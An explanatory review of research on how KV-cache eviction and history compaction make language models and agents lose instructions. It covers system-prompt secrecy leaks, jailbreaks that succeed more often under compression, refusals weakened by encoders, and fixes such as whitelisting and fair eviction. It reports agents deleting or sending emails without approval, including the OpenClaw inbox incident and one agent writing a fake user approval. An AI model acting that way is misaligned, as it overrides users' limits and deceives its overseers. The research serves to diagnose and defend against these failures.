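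SnapKV uses only the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, called the observation window. It keeps those tokens and the earlier ones that received the most attention from them. The idea is that the end of a prompt, which often contains the question, predicts which earlier tokens will be useful for the answer.

The weights below are made up for illustration. The prompt is a start marker followed by "Never quote prices. Answer briefly." (ignoring punctuation). Each row shows how one token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it.

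| | Start | never | quote | prices | answer | briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | | | | | |
| never | 0.6 | 0.4 | | | | |
| quote | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | | |
| prices | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| answer | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| briefly | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total (H2O)** | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Last two rows (SnapKV)** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |

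Suppose the cache has room for four of the six entries:

- StreamingLLM, set to keep the first token and the last three, keeps the start marker and "prices answer briefly".
- H2O, set to keep the last two tokens and the two others with the highest totals, keeps the start marker and "never answer briefly".
- SnapKV, with a window of two tokens, keeps the start marker and "quote answer briefly".

All three keep both words of "answer briefly" but only one word of "never quote prices", a different word each time. SnapKV keeps "quote", which also shows the distortion that Geh and colleagues describe. In the row for "briefly", evicting "never" and "prices" removes 0.2 of the attention, so the weight on "quote" rises from 0.2 to 0.25, while "never", which made the instruction a prohibition, gets no weight.

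When tokens are ranked by the total attention they receive, early tokens have an advantage because more tokens come after them and can attend to them. The version of H2O that Chen, Geh and colleagues tested divides each total by the number of tokens that could have contributed to it. Tokens tend to attend to their neighbours, so an early token gets little attention from the many tokens far away, which lowers its average. As a result, this version tends to favour the end of a prompt.

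None of these rules checks whether a word forbids anything. A perfect rule is probably unattainable. Geh and colleagues prove that choosing the best entries is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof covers an easier version of the problem, in which the software can still see every entry and only has to preserve the current output. Real eviction also has to predict which entries will matter for later tokens.

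### A secrecy instruction beside an ordinary one

Chen, Geh and colleagues tested five eviction policies (StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm) on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. TOVA keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token. K-Norm keeps the tokens whose keys have the smallest magnitude, because such keys usually attract more attention. It doesn't measure attention itself.

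The first tests used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. As compression with StreamingLLM increased, the models stopped following some types of instruction much sooner than others. For example, when a prompt contained several instructions, under light compression the models almost always followed those about which language to use, but their performance on them fell quickly as compression increased.

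Some instructions failed early even when they were alone in the prompt, presumably because their meaning depends on a few crucial cache entries. But the ranking of instruction types changed sooner, and differently, when prompts contained several instructions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, and the researchers suspected that the policy was also evicting a larger share of entries from some instructions than from others.

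To test this, they turned the IFEval instructions into system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation. Each prompt contained an ordinary directive and a 56-word secrecy instruction, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to answer any question about them with a stock refusal. In one trial, a user made a request that the directive covered. In another, a user asked the model to reveal its instructions. The researchers compressed only the system prompt and left the user's message intact.

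Leakage here is the share of the directive's text that the reply reproduces in the same order. If a directive has 20 words and the reply contains 15 of them in order, leakage is 0.75.

With the secrecy instruction first, leakage was low under light compression and rose sharply as compression increased. It fell again under very heavy compression because the models had lost too much of the directive to repeat it. Anyone who tested only the heaviest compression would see little leakage and could wrongly conclude that the models were following the secrecy instruction.

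Which cache entries survived largely explains the leaks. Most policies evicted a larger share of the secrecy instruction than of the directive. The gap was especially wide for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which were also the most likely to leak.

However, a leak does not always mean that eviction removed the rule. A similar test used a more forceful secrecy instruction and a question-classification task. With 1,000 to 2,000 words of examples, the results looked much the same. With 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model leaked a great deal before the software had evicted anything.

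### Reversing the order

As mentioned earlier, putting the directive first moved most of the damage to it, which a bias against prohibitions can't explain. The secrecy instruction kept more of its entries than before, but the five policies did not all behave alike:

| Policy | What it scores | Instruction it tended to keep |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Position | The later one |
| H2O | Average attention from later tokens | The later one |
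| SnapKV | Attention from the last few tokens | The later one |
| K-Norm | Magnitude of the key | The earlier one, by a small margin |
| TOVA | Attention from the very last token | The prohibition, in either order |

SnapKV's result follows from its rule for keeping tokens. When the observation window falls inside the last instruction, SnapKV keeps the earlier tokens that instruction attends to most, and these are unlikely to include tokens from an unrelated instruction above it.

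The reversal was uneven. In last place, the secrecy instruction kept a smaller share of its entries than the directive had kept there. Differences in length could produce this gap, so it does not necessarily show a remaining bias against the prohibition.

Suppose a secrecy instruction has 60 tokens, a directive has 40, and the cache has room for 50. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 46.

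| Order | Secrecy instruction kept | Directive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction first | 10 of 60 (17%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Directive first | 46 of 60 (77%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The secrecy instruction keeps 77% of its entries when it comes last and 17% when it comes first. The directive keeps 100% when it comes last and 10% when it comes first. The policy responds only to position, but the results are uneven because the secrecy instruction is longer. If the directive were longer, the imbalance would be reversed.

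The leakage scores in the reversed test also need careful interpretation, because a model can only leak a directive it still has. When the directive comes first and loses most of its entries, leakage may fall because there is less left to reveal, even if the model is no better at keeping secrets. The shares of entries kept are therefore better evidence about eviction than the leakage scores.

StreamingLLM evicts tokens by position alone, so wording can affect which instructions are lost only by changing the number of tokens. H2O and SnapKV use attention to choose, so wording could affect what they evict, but position appears to have had the larger effect. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that agents' summaries were better at keeping constraints that appeared near the end of the history.

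Only the TOVA result suggests that wording matters, and it contradicts the idea that prohibitions look unimportant. Chen, Geh and colleagues speculate that TOVA kept more of the secrecy instruction because the model gives more weight to commands. If so, the cause may be the forceful tone rather than the ban, and TOVA might keep just as much of "Always disclose these instructions".

The experiment can't separate tone from content. In the paper's appendix, the secrecy instruction is printed almost entirely in capitals when it comes first but mostly in lower case when it comes last. If the models received it that way, reversing the order changed the emphasis as well as the position. The instruction also mixes prohibitions with requirements, such as giving the stock refusal and otherwise responding normally.

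A cleaner test would keep the position fixed and change only the meaning, for example by comparing "Do not reveal these instructions" with "Do reveal these instructions". If an eviction policy removed the same share of both, it would have no bias against prohibitions. Such a test could also count how often the policy keeps the word "not", which the shares for whole instructions don't measure.

### Protecting tokens and equalizing shares

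Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two repairs without enlarging the cache. In the first, whitelisting, a person chooses tokens that the policy may not evict, and the policy fills the remaining space as usual. The researchers protected tokens only in the secrecy instruction, which left less space for everything else.

The second, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length:

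entries for an instruction = total entries kept × (its length / length of the whole prompt)

If the cache had room for 50 entries, a 60-token secrecy instruction would get 30 and a 40-token directive would get 20. The policy then selects which entries to keep within each instruction separately.

Each repair's gain is the average of the increase in accuracy on the directive and the reduction in leakage. A gain of 0.20 could mean that leakage fell by 0.40 and accuracy stayed the same. The table shows the average gains when the policies evicted between 40% and 70% of the entries.

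| Policy | Whitelisting, Llama | Whitelisting, Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TOVA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| H2O | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-Norm | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Fair eviction helped StreamingLLM most, as one would expect if unequal shares were causing the leaks. The wording of the secrecy instruction may also have helped. Fair StreamingLLM keeps the last part of each instruction, and this one ends by repeating the ban, telling the model not to include the instructions in its response. An instruction that ended with an unimportant remark might have gained less.

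The researchers describe the improvement as consistent, which somewhat overstates the results for fair eviction. Some gains, such as H2O's on Llama, were smaller than their reported margin of variation. When the average also included lighter compression, fair eviction made K-Norm on Qwen very slightly worse.

The Qwen results suggest that eviction has two separate faults. It can remove more of one instruction than the other, and it can remove the wrong tokens within an instruction. K-Norm already removed nearly equal shares of the two instructions, so making the shares exactly equal (fair eviction) gained almost nothing, but protecting the right tokens (whitelisting) gained 0.08. Whitelisting also did much better than fair eviction for SnapKV, TOVA and H2O on Qwen, so their main fault there appears to have been removing the wrong tokens. This may depend on the model, because the two repairs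 did about equally well on Llama.

Developers can also go only part of the way towards equal shares. The researchers varied a setting, λ, from 0 (the policy's usual shares) to 1 (equal shares), and counted how often each value gave a result that no other value beat on both accuracy and leakage. With StreamingLLM, λ = 0 did so 45% of the time and λ = 1 did so 75% of the time. It makes sense that equal shares didn't always do so, because they assume that both instructions matter equally and are equally wordy. A short ban may need all of its tokens even when a rambling directive could lose half of its own without harm.

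Both repairs require knowing where each instruction begins and ends. This is feasible for a system prompt that a developer wrote in advance, but harder for a rule that a user mentions halfway through a conversation. Whitelisting also stopped working when the researchers evicted more than 70% of the entries, because the protected tokens alone no longer fitted in the cache.

Average scores can hide such failures. Geh and colleagues found that StreamingLLM ranked first among the methods they compared on one question-answering task with a small Llama model, but last on a test of finding information hidden in a long text. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) limits how often eviction may make a response worse than it would be with the full cache. But that limit applies across all requests, so a rule that matters in only one request in a thousand could still be lost every time it matters.

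### Do trained refusals survive?

A secrecy instruction exists only in the prompt, so the model can't recover it once eviction removes it. Training builds the refusal to help with a crime into the model itself, where eviction can't delete it, and the prompt only has to trigger it. Researchers can test whether a refusal comes from training or from the prompt by removing the written safety instructions and checking whether the model still refuses.

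Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran this test in their study comparing a keyword filter with a trained classifier. Each of their 200 prompts contained safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then a harmful request. After the small model Qwen2.5-3B had read a prompt, the software kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. That 30% would have been filler and the request, so almost none of the safety instructions survived.

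| Test on Qwen2.5-3B | Refusals found by keywords, before and after | Refusals found by classifier, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| SnapKV instead | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| No safety instructions | 99.0% → 79.0% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Official HarmBench requests | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |

The model was mostly still refusing, but in different words. When the keyword filter and the classifier gave different results, a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases. The gap between the two was even larger for Llama-3.2-3B, where the refusal rate measured by keywords fell from 96% to 39% and the classifier found refusals every time.

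The keyword count fell slightly more when there were no safety instructions to evict (third row), so losing those instructions can't be the main cause of the change in phrasing. Protecting more of the earliest tokens helped a little. With 64 protected instead of 4, the filter found refusals 87.5% of the time, and protecting 128 brought no further improvement.

The classifier also recorded fewer refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The drop was nine out of 200, which chance would not easily explain.

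The main test was mild in one respect, because the harmful request came at the end of the prompt and stayed in the cache, where the model could always access it.

### When the request itself is compressed

Eviction may do more damage when it removes parts of the request. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. Jailbreaks written by a different model succeeded 30% of the time with the full cache and 63% of the time when an eviction method called FastKV kept 25% of the tokens. For jailbreaks that Llama wrote itself, the rate rose only from 44% to 51%.

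They argue that the disguise attracts most of the attention, so the policy evicts the words that reveal the harmful purpose and leaves too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. This would be another case where eviction based on attention scores removes the words that matter most for safety, although here those words are not restrictions.

AnchorKV is designed to correct the scores. Its developers computed a direction that represents harm by averaging the keys for a set of harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. The software measures how far each token points in that direction and subtracts a penalty from its attention score. Ni and Lao report that this made the model safer and only slightly less useful, but that too strong a penalty backfired because it removed too much of the prompt's content.

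If models comply with harmful requests because the harmful words have been evicted, a penalty that makes eviction of those words more likely should increase compliance, not reduce it. The penalty may instead work by leaving the model with too little of the request to carry it out. Either way, AnchorKV would not protect an instruction such as "never quote prices", which is unrelated to the kind of harm it measures.

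Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, also found that eviction makes models easier to jailbreak. They tested six compression methods on several models of about 8 billion parameters. Performance on all tasks was stable when at least 40% of the cache remained. Below that, safety, arithmetic and programming suffered most, while general knowledge and common sense held up better. In the safety tests, the models concentrated their attention on the system prompt, which may be one reason losing entries harmed safety so much. But Ni and Lao cite earlier work in which SnapKV, at typical settings, hardly changed how often jailbreaks succeeded.

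A different kind of compression can weaken refusals without evicting anything. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, used encoders, which are separate models that turn a text into a shorter series of vectors. The main model never sees the original words. Nguyen and Lin encoded entire harmful requests in this way and counted refusals:

| Model and encoder | Full text | Compressed |
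|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 with ICAE | 63% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 with ARC | 21% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B with ICAE | 97% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ARC | 96% | 37% |

The models could still follow the question after it was compressed. Llama 3.1 declined to explain how to blackmail someone when it read the question in words, but when it received the compressed version, it called the question clever and began to offer strategies.

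To find out why, Nguyen and Lin searched two of the models for a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers. Harmful requests activated this pattern strongly in plain text but not in compressed form, where the activity resembled that for requests the model answers. Nguyen and Lin attribute this to the encoders' training, which rewards preserving what a text says but not whatever triggers a refusal.

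The test was deliberately harsh. Systems of this kind normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text, so the drop may be much smaller in everyday use. The models are also small and fairly old. Still, the result shows that a system can preserve the meaning of a request but fail to respond to it as it should.

Nguyen and Lin reversed much of the loss. They encoded a set of prompts with and without an added remark that the request violated the model's safety guidelines, and averaged the difference between the two versions. They then added this average difference to the compressed form of new requests that a small classifier judged unsafe. On HarmBench, the strongest setting raised Mistral's refusals from 16.5% to 57.5%, the same rate as with the full text. It hardly affected harmless requests.

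This repair works only because the model can already refuse. It could not restore a lost instruction never to email a customer without approval, because the classifier would not flag an ordinary email as unsafe. The words of a rule like that have to stay in the cache.

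## How often agents lose users' restrictions when their history is summarized

In tests with histories of around 100,000 tokens, most summaries left out most of the users' standing instructions. In two studies, agents then did something forbidden in about 30% of trials. Summaries of short histories lost far fewer instructions. Neither study counted how many ordinary facts the same summaries lost, so they don't show whether restrictions disappear first.

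### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set size. Wang and colleagues express the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window, and α is the fraction of the window that may fill up first. Settings vary widely. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for an open-source personal agent, gives a trigger of 750,000 tokens for a model with a million-token window. AWS's *Compaction* lists a default of 150,000 on Amazon's cloud service, and Chen cites developers who compact at 5,000 to 20,000.

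The software then has a model summarize the history. Under a default prompt from Anthropic, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, the model should write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw uses a prompt called Pi, whose template has a heading for constraints and preferences. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own prompt if the default summary drops something necessary for a later turn.

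OpenClaw now limits the summarizing model's input to about 40,000 tokens, so the model may not receive the whole history. When the history is longer, OpenClaw gives half of that space to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages, and the rest to samples of everything else. If the user's older messages don't all fit, it picks some from across the history and may leave out a rule that the user stated only once.

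Finally, the summary replaces the older messages, and the agent works from the summary and whatever follows it. Many systems keep the latest messages word for word. OpenClaw also keeps the full history on disk, but the agent doesn't see it unless something retrieves it.

### The agent that emptied an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

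The agent began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots show it planning to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue told it three times in about two minutes to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. A researcher quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said it deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

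Yue blamed compaction. She said the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the summary, which none of these accounts quotes. She also said she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one.

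Losing the original instruction can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. Perhaps it didn't read them until it had finished what it was doing. Her messages also all contained other words besides "stop", and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her a plain "stop" is a built-in command.

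### Repeating the incident in a laboratory

Wang and colleagues based the email experiment described earlier on Yue's account. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, could list, read, delete and send emails. Whenever it stopped, a script prompted it to continue but never approved a deletion. At 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history using the Pi prompt.

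The agent deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

The 100 sessions came from only 20 separate summaries, so the results are less certain than those from 100 independent sessions would be. The researchers continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Go on". Fifteen of the 20 summaries had lost the rule.

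The comparison before and after compaction is also imperfect, because the agent was further into the job afterwards and no group of agents continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history. The test that restated the rule is a better control because it used the same summaries and mailboxes. In one of that test's 13 sessions with deletions, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

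### Fifteen instructions in long histories

To test more kinds of instruction, the same researchers wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each one into 50 long histories in each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and online research. That made 750 tests per setting. They put the constraint in the user's first message, usually after the words "For the rest of this session", except when they were testing the effect of its position.

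Only five of the 15 instructions clearly restrict what the agent may do or reveal. They tell the agent to wait for approval before acting and not to send messages, give the user's name, write down the user's phone number or open confidential files. Most of the others are preferences, working methods or output formats, such as using metric units, searching the web before answering or replying in bullet points. One, "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands", removes a restraint, so an agent that lost it would become more cautious.

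GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still stated the constraint clearly enough for an agent to follow it. Its verdicts matched a human reader's in all 50 cases checked and a Gemini model's in 98.5% of nearly 2,000 cases. The verdicts therefore seem reliable, although they don't distinguish constraints that the summary dropped from those it badly weakened.

The table shows the share of constraints that survived.

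| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4, Anthropic prompt | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen3, Anthropic prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss, Pi prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

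Wang and colleagues emphasize the average of all these results, 17%, but it depends heavily on which methods they included. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, and the other methods averaged 6%. GPT-5.4-mini also had the harder task, with histories of 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000. Testing it cost about $800. The researchers did not test larger commercial models, which might keep more restrictions.

Two of the methods could hardly have scored above zero. One kept only the last five turns, which almost never included the constraint. The other, LLMLingua-2, had to cut 100,000 tokens to 500, which would leave few sentences of any kind intact. Even the written summaries were so short that they must have left out most of the facts in the history as well as most of the constraints.

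### Artificial histories and real ones

The chat histories were the most artificial, because the researchers made each one long enough by joining an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics. A summarizer might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied, even though the user had said it covered the whole session. This may be why even GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept only 7% of constraints in the chat histories. But joining conversations can't explain all the losses, because each 100,000-token research history was a single session, and no open model kept more than 20% of constraints in those histories.

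Another problem with inserting a constraint into an existing history is that the agent wrote its replies without having seen the constraint. If an instruction to use only bullet points is followed by dozens of replies in paragraphs, the summarizer could easily treat the instruction as no longer applying.

A further test avoided both problems by using 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes and that coding agents had seen while working. Model-written summaries kept between 21% and 28.6% of them. Keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because the agent sometimes repeated a constraint as it worked. Most of the constraints came from paragraphs containing words such as "don't", "cannot" or "never", so this set is probably closer to the restrictions that worry critics.

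### How much disobedience does compaction cause?

To measure obedience as well as retention, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss a question about each constraint and offered two answers, one that complied and one that did not. These are the results for tool use:

| What the model received | Chose the compliant answer |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 65% |
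| Summary written with the Pi prompt | 61% |
| The same kind of summary, with the constraint added at the end | 98% |

They convert such scores into "effective retention", the share of the possible improvement that survives compaction:

effective retention = (score with the summary − score without the constraint) / (score with the constraint added at the end − score without the constraint)

Here that is (61 − 46) / (98 − 46), or about 28%. The same calculation for the full history gives only about 36%. Even with the full history, the model often ignored an instruction from 100,000 tokens earlier, so most of the disobedience in this test would have happened without compaction. Two other models complied more often with a summary than with the full history, Qwen3 at 60% versus 46% and Gemma-4 at 46% versus 39%.

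The effect was much larger in a more realistic test, in which gpt-oss could write freely and use tools. It complied with the user's constraints 73% of the time when it had the full history and 32% when it had the summary. In one case, the user had asked to be the one who sent all emails, but after the history was summarized, the model sent one itself. This test is better evidence about agents than multiple-choice questions are, although it covers only six of the constraints.

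Losing constraints did less harm when they came from real software requests. After compaction, the model still chose the compliant answer 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% when the constraint was added at the end. Many of these constraints may have matched what the model would have done anyway. The researchers couldn't check this by removing the constraints, because the agent had worked with them in view and its history might still have reflected them.

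### What helps an instruction survive

Summaries hardly grow as histories get longer. For tool use, gpt-oss with the Pi prompt wrote an average of 533 tokens to summarize a 10,000-token history and 631 to summarize a 100,000-token one. The longer summaries had to cover ten times as much material in almost the same space, which probably explains much of why retention falls as histories get longer.

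The same summarizer also kept constraints more often when they appeared later in the history. With a 100,000-token history, it kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. When Wang and colleagues halved the history, it kept 59%, 70% and 81%, respectively. The earliest constraints gained most, as one would expect if constraints are lost partly because they are far from the request to summarize.

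Emphasis had a smaller effect. With the Anthropic prompt, the compactor gpt-oss kept 22% of constraints labelled important, up from 9% without the label. Adding "For the rest of this session" instead raised retention to 19%, and using both raised it to 24%. Repetition helped most over the first ten or so mentions.

Changing the summarizing prompt can greatly affect how many constraints are kept, but not reliably. The Pi prompt includes an explicit request for constraints, yet gpt-oss kept none of those in the chat histories when it used that prompt. The researchers then added an instruction to the Anthropic prompt to preserve every lasting constraint, which raised retention in chat from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3.

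The results by type of constraint do not suggest that summaries lose prohibitions first. The three constraints on information are all prohibitions, such as "Never include my name". In tool use, gpt-oss with the Pi prompt kept 53% of them, compared with 51% of preferences. The three constraints on working methods did worst overall, and they are all requirements, such as always searching the web first. Three examples of each type are too few to settle the question, and constraints on actions sometimes did as badly as those on methods. In the coding sessions described earlier, however, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost limits and working instructions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

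### Workplace rules under compaction

Chen tested whether agents still followed nine workplace rules after compaction. Each session began with one of these rules, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule, for example by addressing an email to someone outside the company, so the violation counts didn't depend on a model's judgment.

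The table shows how often each model took the forbidden action. Each model had 27 trials per column.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
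| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| **All seven** | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Agents with no rule took the forbidden action only 47% of the time (first column), so the 30% after compaction means that compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rules' effect. DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had never received a rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden task look normal, but for DeepSeek the difference is only 16 trials against 10, which could be chance. The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

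Compaction raised violations most for organizational rules, by an average of 50 points across five rules. These covered outside emails, the language of emails, the channel for reports, the region for database work and a spending limit. The average rise was 6 points for four safety norms, such as bans on reading a secret key or disabling audit logs. Models often refuse requests to do these things even without a rule, so the smaller rise doesn't show that summaries keep safety norms better.

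### Did the missing rule cause the violations?

Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 trials where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. Some trials involved deliberate interference, which Chen found could make summaries more likely to drop a rule.

A model judged whether each rule had survived, but less reliably than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A simple keyword check agreed with the model on only 83% of cases. Chen also took a majority vote of three models on 81 cases, but one of the three marked every rule as lost, so a rule counted as kept only if the other two both marked it as kept. The main pattern still held under every method, with violation rates of 0% or 1% when the rule had survived and around 40% when it hadn't.

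A direct experiment with GLM is more convincing. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back. GLM also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so Chen concludes that length was not the cause. That is reasonable for short histories, but gpt-oss often ignored constraints in uncompressed histories of 100,000 tokens.

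Chen next tested the five organizational rules with one model writing the summary and another acting on it. The table shows the violation rates, each from 15 trials.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record depended largely on its own summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke rules in about half the trials. The agent also matters, since with the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules 93% of the time and Claude 33%. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent is therefore too strong.

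A model that summarizes well in one program can fail in another. GLM broke no rules after compaction in the main test, but it broke 70% of them when Chen used LangMem, a widely available memory tool. AutoGen, a framework that kept only recent messages, dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 trials.

### Where the rule is kept, and how often the history is summarized

A rule is safer outside the part of the history that the software rewrites. When Chen put the same rules in the system message, which the software preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Yue's instruction was an ordinary chat message, so it was in the group with the largest increase.

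Rules can be lost each time an agent's history is compacted. If each summary kept 80% of the remaining rules, 41% would survive four rounds. Chen found that violations rose from 0% before any compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues found that agents' summaries lost more rules as compactions accumulated in a long programming task.

### Why the two studies' numbers differ

Both studies report a violation rate of 30%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Every session in Chen's main test ended with a request for the forbidden action, whereas in the inbox experiment nobody asked the agent to delete anything.

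They differ much more on retention. Summaries in Chen's tests kept up to 88% of rules, while the average in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues was 17%. Much of the difference seems to come from how severely each study shortened the text:

| Test | Length before | Length after | Times shorter | Instructions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 300-word limit | 5,900 tokens | 400 tokens | 15 | 88% |
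| Wang and colleagues, short tool-use history | 10,000 | 530–670 | 15–19 | up to about 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, long tool-use history | 100,000 | 630–860 | 120–160 | 19–36% |
| Chen, 15-word limit | 5,900 | 20 | 295 | 23% |

The lengths for Chen are rough estimates that assume the histories were as long as the uncompressed one in the GLM experiment and the summaries reached the word limit. The rows for Wang and colleagues cover only gpt-oss. The two studies found similar retention at similar levels of compression, although they used different rules and models.

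Few developers would limit a summary of an agent's work to 15 words, and with a 300-word limit, agents broke rules in only 7% of trials. Chen defends tight limits by citing industry advice to compact aggressively, but the figures cited concern how early to compact the history, not how short to make the summary.

Even with a higher limit on summary length, a long history can be severely compressed. OpenClaw allows a summary of 16,000 characters by default, or roughly 4,000 tokens of English. A 750,000-token history would have to shrink by a factor of almost 190 to fit, close to the average of 182 in the 100,000-token tests by Wang and colleagues. OpenClaw also keeps recent messages and separately quotes some of the user's latest words, but that may not help with a rule stated once at the start.

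## Are prohibitions lost more often than other instructions?

Some prohibitions are lost more often than other instructions, but nobody has shown that summaries drop them because they forbid something. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped limits on what an agent could touch about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. However, they dropped instructions about how to work just as often as those limits, and many of these instructions forbid nothing. A search found no study comparing "always" and "never" instructions that were otherwise alike.

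### Steady scores under heavy summarizing

The most direct comparison comes from Salle and colleagues, who gave long tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four models ran inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- **PaperBench** asks the agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine learning paper.
- **ProgramBench** asks it to rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read.
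- **PostTrainBench** gives it ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model.

The researchers set compaction to start at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and 2 at the highest.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or later. Gemini rarely used enough tokens to trigger compaction, and scores on PostTrainBench varied too much to show an effect.

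Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent can reread its own work on disk. An agent can therefore keep a steady score on these tests even if its summaries drop the rules.

### Three rules against cheating

ProgramBench gives the agent three rules. The agent must not copy the original program or its source code into the submission, it must not use the internet, and its implementation must be original. The rules are in the first message, which OpenCode replaced with a summary along with the rest of the history. After that, the agent could see a rule only if the summary repeated it.

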